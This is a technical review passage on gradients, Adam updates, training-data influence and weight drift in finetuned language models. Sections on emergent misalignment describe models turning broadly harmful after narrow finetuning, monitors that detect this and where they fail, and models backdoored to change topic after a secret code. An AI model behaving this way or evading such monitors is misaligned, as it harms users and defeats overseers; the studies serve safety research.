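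In 2024, Li and colleagues tested encyclopedia passages of length 100, 500 and 1,000 and found that length had no effect on the gradients. This is good evidence that greater length doesn't always shrink them. But even the shortest passage is long compared with a bare answer, so the test doesn't cover the range where the largest drop occurred.

The gradient's size also depends heavily on how predictable the text already is. In the toy model, it is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so a token with probability 0.2 gives 0.8 and a token with probability 0.99 gives 0.01. A bare answer might be a single token with probability 0.2. A detailed solution might have 20 such tokens and 180 with probability 0.99, for an average of 0.089. That is about a ninth of the bare answer's value because most of the solution's tokens are easy to predict, even though it contains 20 times as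 many hard ones.

In *Spectra*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed predictability more directly by shuffling the tokens within each sentence, which keeps the tokens and the length but destroys the grammar. In Qwen3-0.6B, the largest singular values of the gradient grew by up to 75%. This increase may help explain why Altaf's training on shuffled words gave an unusually concentrated weight diff, though Huang and colleagues measured gradients at fixed checkpoints, not the change over a training run.

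They also tested the effect of token frequency by dividing each token's loss by how often that token occurs in the corpus. A token that makes up 5% of the text normally contributes 100 times as many terms to the loss as one that makes up 0.05%, and the division cancels that difference. The largest singular value fell by more than 25%, so frequent tokens account for a substantial part of the strongest direction.

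Huang and colleagues add that both changes affect almost only the strongest directions. They base this on absolute changes, which would be largest in the strongest directions even if every singular value changed by the same percentage, so relative changes would be a better test.

Minibatch noise is the part of a gradient that depends on which examples are in the batch. Suppose the gradient over all the data has norm 1 and each example adds unrelated noise of norm 10. A single example's gradient then has a norm of about 10, while the average of 500 examples' gradients has a norm of about 1.1. Averaging the 500 separate norms would still give about 10, so a study should state whether it averaged the gradients or their norms.

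In *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026) measured gradient noise in a 124-million-parameter model during pretraining. They treated a large-batch gradient as the signal and subtracted it from small-batch gradients to isolate the noise. The noise's largest singular values often exceeded the norm of the signal, and their directions were nearly perpendicular to the signal's main directions. A strong direction in a small-batch gradient may therefore be mostly noise.

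This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who trace the strong directions to common features of language. But they also averaged gradients over a batch of 1,024 and measured how noisy smaller batches were along the directions of that average. Relative to the signal, the noise was smallest in the strongest directions and grew steadily in the weaker ones. A small-batch gradient can contain both kinds of strong direction, and repeating the measurement with larger batches shows which persist. Effective rank gives the weak directions considerable influence, so it may be especially sensitive to noise.

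Gradient size depends on how a model's weights are scaled. For example, doubling a query matrix and halving the key matrix, the symmetry described earlier, halves the query gradient and doubles the key gradient. Li and colleagues found two peaks in the layer profiles of Gemma 2 models, one in Qwen2 and none in Llama 3. Differences in weight scaling could contribute to these patterns.

The next table shows which properties of the text each comparison held fixed.

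| Comparison | Length | Words | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer and detailed solution | Different | Different | Different |
| Correct and sentence-shuffled solutions | Same in total | Same in total | Same |
| High-scoring and low-scoring instruction data | Not matched | Not matched | Not matched |
| s1.1 and GSM8K | Not matched | Not matched | Same |
| Short and long solutions (Lan and colleagues) | Different | Different | Different |
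| Original and token-shuffled text | Same | Same | Same |

The two shuffling experiments are the best controlled, and both mainly show that gradients grow when text becomes incoherent. The claims about reasoning and data quality rest on the comparisons with the weakest controls.

### Why a gradient is not an update

Even a perfectly controlled gradient doesn't show how far the weights would move. With the Adam optimizer, the update is

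ΔW = −η M / (√V + ε)

where η is the learning rate, M and V hold each weight's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, as described earlier, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01 at the first step. After Adam's standard correction for starting its averages at zero, M and √V are both 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. M/√V is therefore 1 for both weights, so Adam moves both by the full learning rate. Plain gradient descent would move the first weight 100 times as far as the second.

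The table extends the example to 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and adds a weight whose gradient alternates between 1 and −1. The newest gradient counts for 10% of M, a common setting.

| Gradient at each step | Net movement, plain gradient descent | Net movement, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Always 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 1 and −1 in turn | 0 | about 0.00002 |

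Under Adam, the weight with a small, steady gradient moves about 50 times as far as the weight with a large, alternating one. On a map of gradient sizes, the weight that moves less would have the higher value.

Adam can also raise or lower the effective rank. A gradient with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.01) has an effective rank of about 1.06. Adam's first step makes the entries equal in size, so the step is proportional to a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and has an effective rank of 2. A gradient with rows (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01) also has an effective rank of about 1.06, but its first step has four equal entries and a rank of exactly 1. Whether the effective rank rises or falls depends on how the gradient's strongest direction is spread over the entries.

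Both effects appear in real pretraining runs. Jiang and colleagues found that Adam's updates had more even singular values than the raw gradients. Huang and colleagues found that the strongest 1.5% of directions held about 97% of the energy of V, so they largely set the divisor for every other direction too. Entries of the update in the weaker directions were roughly 100 times smaller than if V had contained only those directions. V may look different in a short finetuning run.

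Other parts of the optimizer further weaken the link between gradient size and weight change. Because of momentum, the running average M, most of each step comes from earlier batches. Gradient clipping usually shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, so batches with unusually large gradients have less influence, but the proportions between layers stay the same. If clipping shrank every batch's gradient by the same factor, Adam's division would cancel the effect. Weight decay moves weights even when their gradients are zero.

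LoRA trains the factors B and A of the update ΔW = BA instead of applying the full matrix's gradient G directly. Leaving out the scaling constant, the gradient of B is GAᵀ and the gradient of A is BᵀG. LoRA usually starts with B at zero, so A receives no gradient at the first step, however large G is. A layer that the developer has frozen can have the largest gradient in the model even though its weights never change.

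The layers with the largest gradients therefore need not be the ones whose weights drift most. Li and colleagues found larger gradients in the earlier layers when training on bare answers, while Harada and colleagues found that SFT changed the upper layers' weights most. The two studies used different models and data, so their results are not directly comparable. A direct comparison would require recording every layer's gradients, optimizer updates and net drift in the same run.

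## Following gradients and weights through a training run

The final weight diff is the sum of all the updates in a run. If w_0 holds the base weights and u_t is the change the optimizer makes at step t, then after T steps

w_T − w_0 = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_T

Many different sequences of updates can add up to the same change in weights, so two checkpoints aren't enough to determine how training got from one to the other. Checkpoints saved along the way narrow down the possibilities, and gradients computed at those checkpoints can link a change to particular training examples.

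### Path length and net displacement

Path length is the total length of all the updates, Σ‖u_t‖. Net displacement, the weight drift described earlier, is the length of their sum, ‖Σu_t‖. It equals the path length only if every update points in the same direction, and is otherwise shorter.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 1, and training takes five steps.

| Step | Update | Weights afterwards | Cosine with previous update |
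|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0) | (1.3, 1) | none |
| 2 | (0.3, 0) | (1.6, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0.1) | (1.6, 1.1) | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0) | (1.3, 1.1) | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.3, 0) | (1, 1.1) | 1 |

The first weight moves a total distance of 1.2 and returns to its starting value before the third update moves it by 0.1. Its path length is 1.3 and its net displacement is 0.1. A run with only the third update would produce the same diff with a path length of 0.1. The two final models are identical, so no test of them could tell the runs apart.

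The cosine between successive updates is close to 1 while training keeps moving in one direction and negative when it turns back. In the table, this cosine never falls below 0, even though the last two updates undo the first two. The cosine between the second and fourth updates is −1, so a researcher should also compare updates that are further apart.

Momentum is another reason to compare steps that are far apart. Adam's running average of the gradient usually keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. So even if the gradients are pure noise, neighbouring averages have a cosine of about 0.9, which could look like steady progress. The cosine falls to about 0.12 for averages 20 steps apart.

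The ratio of displacement to path length also needs a baseline. Without momentum, 10,000 equal steps in unrelated directions end about 100 step lengths from the start, a ratio of 1%. A ratio this low is normal for noisy training and doesn't mean that later steps systematically reversed earlier ones.

Path length calculated from saved checkpoints is a lower bound on the true path length, because movements between checkpoints can cancel out. In the example, saving the weights after steps 2 and 5 gives a path length of 1.21 instead of 1.3. In closely spaced bf16 checkpoints, rounding also hides many of the small updates.

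### How a step on one example changes the loss on another

Suppose the optimizer takes one plain gradient step on a training example A. If g_A is the gradient of the loss on A and η is the learning rate, the update is −ηg_A. For a small update u, the loss on another example, B, changes by about g_B·u, where g_B is the gradient of the loss on B at the same weights. Substituting the update gives

change in loss on B ≈ −η g_A·g_B

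Training on A lowers the loss on B if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. If the dot product is zero, training on A does not change the loss on B, to a first approximation.

In the earlier one-weight model, both gradients are −0.5 at w = 0 if A and B have the same correct token. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss on B falls by 0.025, and it actually falls by 0.0247. If B's correct token is the other one, its gradient is +0.5 and the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.025. It actually rises by 0.0253.

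The approximation fails for large steps because the gradient changes along the way. With a learning rate of 10, the formula predicts that the loss on B falls by 2.5, but the loss starts at only 0.693 and can't go below zero.

### Tracing a change back to training data

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this formula into a method called TracIn. To estimate how much a training example z affected the loss on a test example z′, they add up the predicted reductions over every step that used z:

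TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_t g_t(z)·g_t(z′)

Here g_t(z) is the gradient on z at step t. If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example gets its own term divided by b. Training examples with positive scores are "proponents" of the test prediction, and those with negative scores are "opponents".

The method approximates an exact calculation. If every training step used a single example, a researcher could record how much the loss on z′ fell at each step and credit that fall to the example used in that step. The credits would add up to the total fall in the loss on z′ over the run.

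Replaying every step takes too much compute, so in practice the method uses a few saved checkpoints. It assumes that each example was used once between consecutive checkpoints, and it uses the gradients at the first checkpoint after that.

Garima and colleagues tested the approximations on small image classifiers. In a network of 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. For a larger network that recognises animals and vehicles, they gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two other methods.

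The second test ranked examples by their influence on themselves, which is the sum of η_t‖g_t(z)‖², so it used only the size of each gradient. It therefore doesn't show that the method can trace a prediction on a different example back to the training examples responsible for it.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. Mislabelled deer and frogs were more prominent in the ranking at the 30th checkpoint, and mislabelled trucks at the 150th, probably because the model learned different classes at different times. For the digit network, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss flattens. Someone who has only the finished model therefore has one of the least useful checkpoints for this purpose.

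Missing checkpoints can also hide fast learning. If the probability of a correct token rises from 0.5 to 0.99 between two checkpoints, its gradient in the one-weight model shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. The practical version uses the second checkpoint, where the example's influence on itself is 2,500 times smaller than at the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

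The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and single-example batches, assumptions that *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Adam can reverse the sign of an influence. Suppose example A has the gradient (1, 0.1) and example B has (−0.2, 1). Their dot product is −0.1, so a plain gradient step on A raises the loss on B. Adam's first step on A changes each weight by −η, where η is the learning rate, and lowers the loss on B by about 0.8η.

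A researcher who has recorded the actual updates can still use g_B·u to estimate how each step changed the loss on B. Attributing that change to individual training examples is harder, because Adam's update also depends on earlier batches. Garima and colleagues note that the formula needs to change for Adam, though they expect the checkpoint version to keep the same form.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) extends the sum to whole datasets and also describes how a few outlying examples with very large gradients can get too much of the credit. Dividing the dot product by the two gradient norms removes this effect, but also removes real differences in how strongly the examples affected the weights.

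An example can score highly even if the model would have turned out almost the same without it. If the training data contains ten near-copies of an example, for instance, all ten can score highly, yet deleting one may change almost nothing. Text that was not in the training data can also score highly, because a researcher can calculate a score for any text. The score then estimates what the text would have contributed at those checkpoints.

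### Gradients in a small subspace

If the gradients of a run stay within a few directions, a researcher could describe the whole path with a short list of numbers. The usual measure is the share of each gradient's squared length that remains after projection onto a chosen subspace, ‖Pg‖²/‖g‖², where g is the gradient and P is the projection. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random gradient would have an average share of 1% in any fixed 10-dimensional subspace, so a share of 80% would be far above chance.

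The idea that gradients settle into a small subspace during training dates back at least to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces* that language models' finetuning gradients "rapidly converge to a small subspace", but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it in their main argument.

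Their own method provides indirect evidence. It estimates gradients without a backward pass by perturbing the weights slightly and measuring the change in loss. Each matrix is perturbed only within a random low-rank subspace, which is redrawn periodically. This improved on unrestricted perturbations by 7.1% on LLaMA-7B.

So finetuning can make progress while moving in only a few directions at a time, as the earlier experiments with LoRA and random projections also suggest. This doesn't imply that ordinary gradients stay in one small subspace, because the method keeps replacing the subspace it uses and evidently doesn't need a special one. On a sentiment test with a 1.3-billion-weight model, random subspaces gave 93.4% accuracy, while subspaces calculated from estimated gradients gave 89.6%.

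Gradients can also have few directions at each step but many over a whole run. If 500 successive updates to a matrix each have rank 1 and point in different directions, their sum can have rank 500. This would explain how gradient subspaces can be small even though Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full finetuning had high rank, which rose with more training.

A subspace may contain most of the gradient but little of the weights' net movement. Suppose the gradient alternates between 10 and −10 along one direction and is always 0.1 along another. The first direction accounts for 99.99% of the gradient's squared length at every step, but after 100 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the net movement is 0 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. A convincing study would therefore find the subspace from early gradients, then report how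 much of the later gradients and of the final weight diff lies within it.

### Learning that starts after training looks finished

A model's behaviour can change long after its training accuracy has levelled off. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, studied this in small transformers trained on artificial facts. The models learned single facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, and had to combine two to answer a question. Some test questions used combinations of relations that had appeared in training, and others used new combinations.

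An eight-layer model trained only on final answers learned to answer new questions with familiar combinations, but only long after it had mastered the training questions. It never learned to handle new combinations, even after millions of steps. When Yao and colleagues added the intermediate fact to the training answers, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on familiar combinations within about 4,000 steps and improved substantially on new ones.

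A researcher who watched only the training loss or gradient size could easily stop the first run too early. Once the model predicts the training answers well, the gradients on those answers shrink, but Adam's rescaling and weight decay can keep changing the weights. At the settings used in these runs, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 63% over 100,000 steps.

Yao and colleagues replaced some of the final answers in the training data with wrong ones and trained a two-layer model. Accuracy on familiar combinations rose and then fell, while accuracy on new combinations stayed flat and then rose. With 40% of the final answers wrong, accuracy after 20,000 steps was 86.6% on familiar combinations and 49.1% on new ones. Comparing only the untrained and final models would show accuracy rising on both and miss the decline on familiar combinations. These were small models trained on artificial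 data, so the timing may be very different in ordinary finetuning.

### Emergent misalignment during training

Emergent misalignment occurs when finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts from outside the training topic.

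*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes a transition during this kind of training. Such a transition could appear in the gradient norms, the direction of the LoRA update or the model's answers. These may change at different times, so finding the order requires measuring all three at the same checkpoints.

A peak in the gradient norm might come from a single unusual batch. The direction of a LoRA update averages over many batches, but it is unstable early in training because the update usually starts at zero. A step of 0.01 at right angles to an update of length 0.01 turns it by 45°, while the same step turns an update of length 1 by only 0.6°. A plot of the direction therefore needs a plot of the length beside it.

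Behaviour can change abruptly even if the weights move smoothly. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how test scores change as the weights move in the direction of an insecure-code finetune or a secure-code one. The region with good scores on a general knowledge test was similarly wide in both directions. The region with safe behaviour was narrow in the insecure direction, so a fairly small further movement could take a model out of it. The experiment moves the weights in a chosen direction, which may differ from the path training took.

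### Training loss as a warning sign

Developers already record training loss, so it seems a natural measure to watch. In the workshop paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models with LoRA on several narrow datasets. In most cases, the lower the loss on the narrow data, the more misaligned the model was on other questions. The relationship was roughly logarithmic and, according to their slides, fluctuated more at low loss.

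They also tested whether a different training path could lead to an equally low loss with less misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. On the two largest question sets, the biggest gap in alignment score between such runs was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100. On a set of only 24 questions, it was 16 to 17 points, which they attribute to the small sample.

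The result suggests that the schedule matters little once the loss is known. But the different schedules often produced similar loss curves, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found meaningfully different solutions. A more demanding test would measure how far apart the final weight diffs are and how their directions differ.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether training loss could warn of misalignment. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights using LoRA and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. For each model, they fitted predictors on four datasets and tested them on three others, which gave 468 test checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

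Their proposed monitor uses activations. Before finetuning, they found seven directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They found each direction by comparing prompts that asked for the trait with prompts that asked for its opposite. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. The table compares this monitor with simpler signals.

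| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Norm of the whole weight diff | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Norm of the weight diff in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The poor result for training loss is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found. They compared runs on the same narrow dataset, where a lower loss means the model has learned more of the harmful material. An alarm has to work on new datasets, and loss also falls when a model learns harmless material such as mathematics.

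The norm of the whole weight diff has the same weakness. Nghiem and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, which changes the norm for reasons unrelated to harm. Norms for separate layers did much better, so the distribution of the change across layers adds information beyond its total size. The comparison did not include gradient norms, so it doesn't show whether they would have given a useful warning.

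The advantage of the seven traits also depends on the type of predictor. Their figures in the table come from a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. A linear predictor using the traits missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. This is no better than the layer norms, whose figures in the table also come from a linear predictor.

### Harmless drift and new training conditions

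Harmless training can also move the activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. The dangerous runs produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while the harmless runs stayed below 0.5%. But the harmless runs moved the activations along the trait directions 72% as far as the dangerous runs did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged only 0.9% of safe ones.

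Monitoring was less reliable when the training conditions changed. A monitor fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints in full finetuning. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors from the smaller models to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model without refitting them, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. After refitting on data from that model, it missed 16.4%.

The training data may also limit such monitors, because a direction that marks a shift toward misalignment in one run may not mark it in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a "misalignment direction" from the activations of a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a version of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

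### The order of events

The monitor raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, so the monitor is better at identifying checkpoints that need a full behavioural test than at giving advance warning.

The checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so the order of the changes in the 16 simultaneous cases is unknown. The spacing needed also depends on the training method. Movement along the trait directions built up over about 60 steps under LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps under full finetuning, where checkpoints every 10 steps would miss most of the change.

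All five of the monitor's false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold, which suggests that the alarms were early rather than wrong. Evaluating only the final models, without intermediate checkpoints, would have missed this pattern.

Even if the activations clearly change before the answers do, the first change may not have caused the second, because the same training examples could have caused both. A researcher can test this more directly by restarting training from a checkpoint saved just before the transition, removing the examples that seem responsible, and seeing whether the transition still happens. For a fair comparison, the restarted run needs the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, and a control run should remove the same number of randomly chosen examples.

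## Whether the size of weight change predicts changes in behaviour

Two finetuning runs can move a model's weights equally far but change its behaviour by very different amounts, because its outputs are far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. For small changes, a standard approximation relates the change in outputs to both the size and the direction of the weight change.

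### Equal steps with unequal effects

The KL divergence from the base model's output probabilities p to the finetuned model's probabilities q is Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), summed over the possible outputs y and averaged over a set of inputs. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. If δ is the whole weight diff written as one long list, and δ is small, then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

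F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to weight changes in each direction. It is the average of ggᵀ over outputs sampled from the base model, where g is the gradient of an output's log-probability. The formula has no term proportional to δ because the KL divergence is at its minimum when δ is zero, so its slope there is zero.

Suppose a model has two weights and its Fisher information matrix is F = diag(100, 1), so the outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. A step of length 0.1 along the first weight gives a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step along the second gives only 0.005, although the two diffs have the same Frobenius norm. Along a fixed direction, however, size does determine the effect, so halving either step cuts its KL divergence to a quarter.

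The approximation fails when a weight change is large enough to change the sensitivity, F. In the one-weight model from earlier, F is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at w = 0. For a step of 0.1 from there, the formula and the exact calculation both give 0.00125. For a step of 10, the formula gives 12.5, but the exact value is 4.3. The formula can also underestimate. At w = 5, the model is nearly certain of the first token, and F is only 0.0066. For a step from there back to w = 0, the formula gives 0.083, but the exact value is 0.65.

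F also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Goel and colleagues built models that change topic only after a secret code. These models could have a KL divergence near zero on ordinary questions and a large one on prompts with the code.

A full Fisher matrix for OLMo-1B would have more than 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers often keep only the diagonal, which ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the Fisher matrix for two weights has rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). Raising one weight by 0.07 and lowering the other by 0.07 gives a KL divergence of about 0.005, but the diagonal alone gives about 0.25, which is 50 times too high.

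### Which measures predicted forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during finetuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, in dozens of SFT and GRPO runs with different settings. The GRPO runs rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL, a much smaller gap than in most of the comparisons described earlier.

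At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept their earlier skills almost intact, while the SFT models lost a good deal of theirs, especially after training on mathematics. The RL models' internal activations also changed less. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the base model was 0.94, compared with 0.56 for the SFT models, measured with a version of CKA that compares only neighbouring texts.

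Repeating RL hundreds of times on a language model takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues searched for predictors of forgetting in a toy setting. They trained a network of about half a million weights on 500 images of digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to tell odd from even, so any even label was correct for an even digit. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any label that was correctly odd or even.

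This design allows models with perfect accuracy to differ widely in KL divergence. Suppose the base network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20%. A finetuned network that keeps those probabilities is always right and has a KL divergence of 0. One that puts 96% on the label 0 and 1% on each of the other four is also always right, but has a KL divergence of about 2.1.

For each candidate measure, a quadratic curve was fitted to forgetting, and R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. In the table, "total variation" means half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

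| Measure of change | R² in the toy setting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base to finetuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, finetuned to base | 0.93 |
| Output probabilities, total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

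All these figures come from the toy network, a small image classifier. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report only one R², 0.71, for the KL divergence from base to finetuned model. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They also write that no weight measure tracked forgetting consistently across their experiments, but the gap between 0.96 and 0.58 was measured only in the toy network. Even there, an R² of 0.58 means that weight change accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting.

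The result for the Fisher-weighted distance is surprising at first, because this distance should closely follow forgetting on clothing images. The Fisher matrix was computed on inputs from the earlier task, so by the formula above, half the squared distance should approximate the KL divergence on those images. But some runs used learning rates as high as 0.001, which probably moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

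Two further tests in the toy setting suggest that KL is more than a correlate of forgetting. In the first, a network was trained with SFT on labels drawn from calculated probabilities. For each digit image, these were the probabilities closest to the base network's that still gave only correct labels. This network forgot less than the RL network did. In the second, a network trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network forgot roughly as much as the RL-trained network. Forgetting depended on the output probabilities the network learned, not on the algorithm used to train it.

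On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two features of RL separately: training on the model's own text and using wrong answers as negative examples. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that used negative examples but took all its text from elsewhere behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own text, rather than the use of negative examples, therefore seems to keep the KL divergence low. They acknowledge that they can't explain why changing the model's outputs on the new task should damage its performance on old ones.

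### Evidence against a simple KL rule

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked the rule in a different setting. They trained instruct models on raw documents, either 5,000 synthetic news passages that contradict what the models had learned or 3,226 biomedical texts. They measured the KL divergence per token on the training documents and correlated it with drops in scores on an instruction-following test and a mathematics test.

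| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative value means that models with a larger KL divergence tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from six points, a limit that Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six points, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.81 to differ from zero at the 5% level, and none of the eight is that large. The table gives reason to doubt that KL predicts forgetting as well everywhere as it did in the toy setting, but it can't show that the relationship reverses.

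Adding a KL penalty to the loss to limit forgetting had mixed results. Finetuning on the news passages lowered the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it. In the 3-billion-weight version of the model, the score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty, but only to 36.2% with it. A penalty that barely reduces the KL divergence would fail to prevent forgetting even if KL determined forgetting exactly, so these results also leave open whether it does.

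Their other results show that the same training can affect a model's scores on different tests very differently, which is a problem for any single measure of change, including weight drift. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news passages lowered its score by 25 points in mathematics and 15 in instruction following, but by less than 2 on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Qwen3-8B lost 10 points in instruction following and gained 6.5 on Big-Bench Hard. Each model's weight diff has only one norm, which can't predict both a large loss on one test and a small loss or a gain on another.

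Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the skills that improved most during a model's post-training usually declined most afterwards. Across seven tests, the earlier gain and the later loss had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

### A random change of the same size

Altaf tested whether the size of a weight change alone matters. He measured how far the developer's post-training had moved each attention and feed-forward matrix in Qwen3-0.6B. He then added random noise to each of these matrices in the base model, with the same Frobenius norm as the change from post-training. The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and the resulting change in the effective rank of the full weight matrices, which the next part discusses.

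| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base plus random change, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base plus random change, second draw | 4.8% | not measured |
| Base plus random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (base plus the real change) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct plus random change | 11.9% | not measured |

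The random change removed almost all of the model's ability to solve these problems, while the real change of exactly the same size produced a working assistant. Giving the random change the real diff's singular values hardly helped, so how concentrated a change is doesn't explain the difference either, which leaves only the directions. Altaf prompted the base model with eight worked examples and the instruct model in its chat format, so 59.5% and 64.5% aren't directly comparable. He used the same prompt before and after adding noise, so this doesn't affect the falls of more than 50 points.

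On Wikipedia text, the real weight change had a larger effect than the random ones. The base model's perplexity was 18.1, and it rose to 33.1 with either kind of random change and to 50.1 with the real one. Altaf's explanation is that an instruct model no longer predicts plain web text well. On GSM8K the random change had the larger effect, so which change matters more depends on the behaviour a researcher measures.

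Random noise probably does so much damage because it moves the weights partly along every sensitive direction in every matrix. Finetuning changes the weights through gradient steps that each lower the loss, which tends to exclude movements that ruin the outputs. In the satellite-image models described earlier, random updates disturbed the main directions less than finetuning did. If the same holds for language models, a change could disturb those directions only slightly and still destroy the model.

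### What an unchanged effective rank can show

Altaf used this experiment to answer a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues (not the *Sparsity Curse* paper), which introduced an editing method called Timber. Wu and colleagues measured the effective rank of the full weight matrices W, not the diffs, in released Llama 3 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training. The effective rank was about 85% of the maximum and hardly changed. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, meaning that it mostly changes how a model answers and adds little ability.

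The measurement is sound. Altaf repeated it on two of their models and found changes of 0.13% for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% for Qwen3-8B. But the inference fails because it assumes that a deep change would have moved the effective rank. The random change cut GSM8K accuracy by 55 points but moved the effective rank by only half a percent. Neither the real change nor a random one of equal size moved it by more than half a percent in any of the seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf tested.

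The effective rank of W is insensitive because a finetuned matrix consists mostly of its pretrained weights. However, the real changes moved the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, so post-training isn't random in this respect. Altaf concludes only that this measurement can't be used to tell whether post-training is deep.

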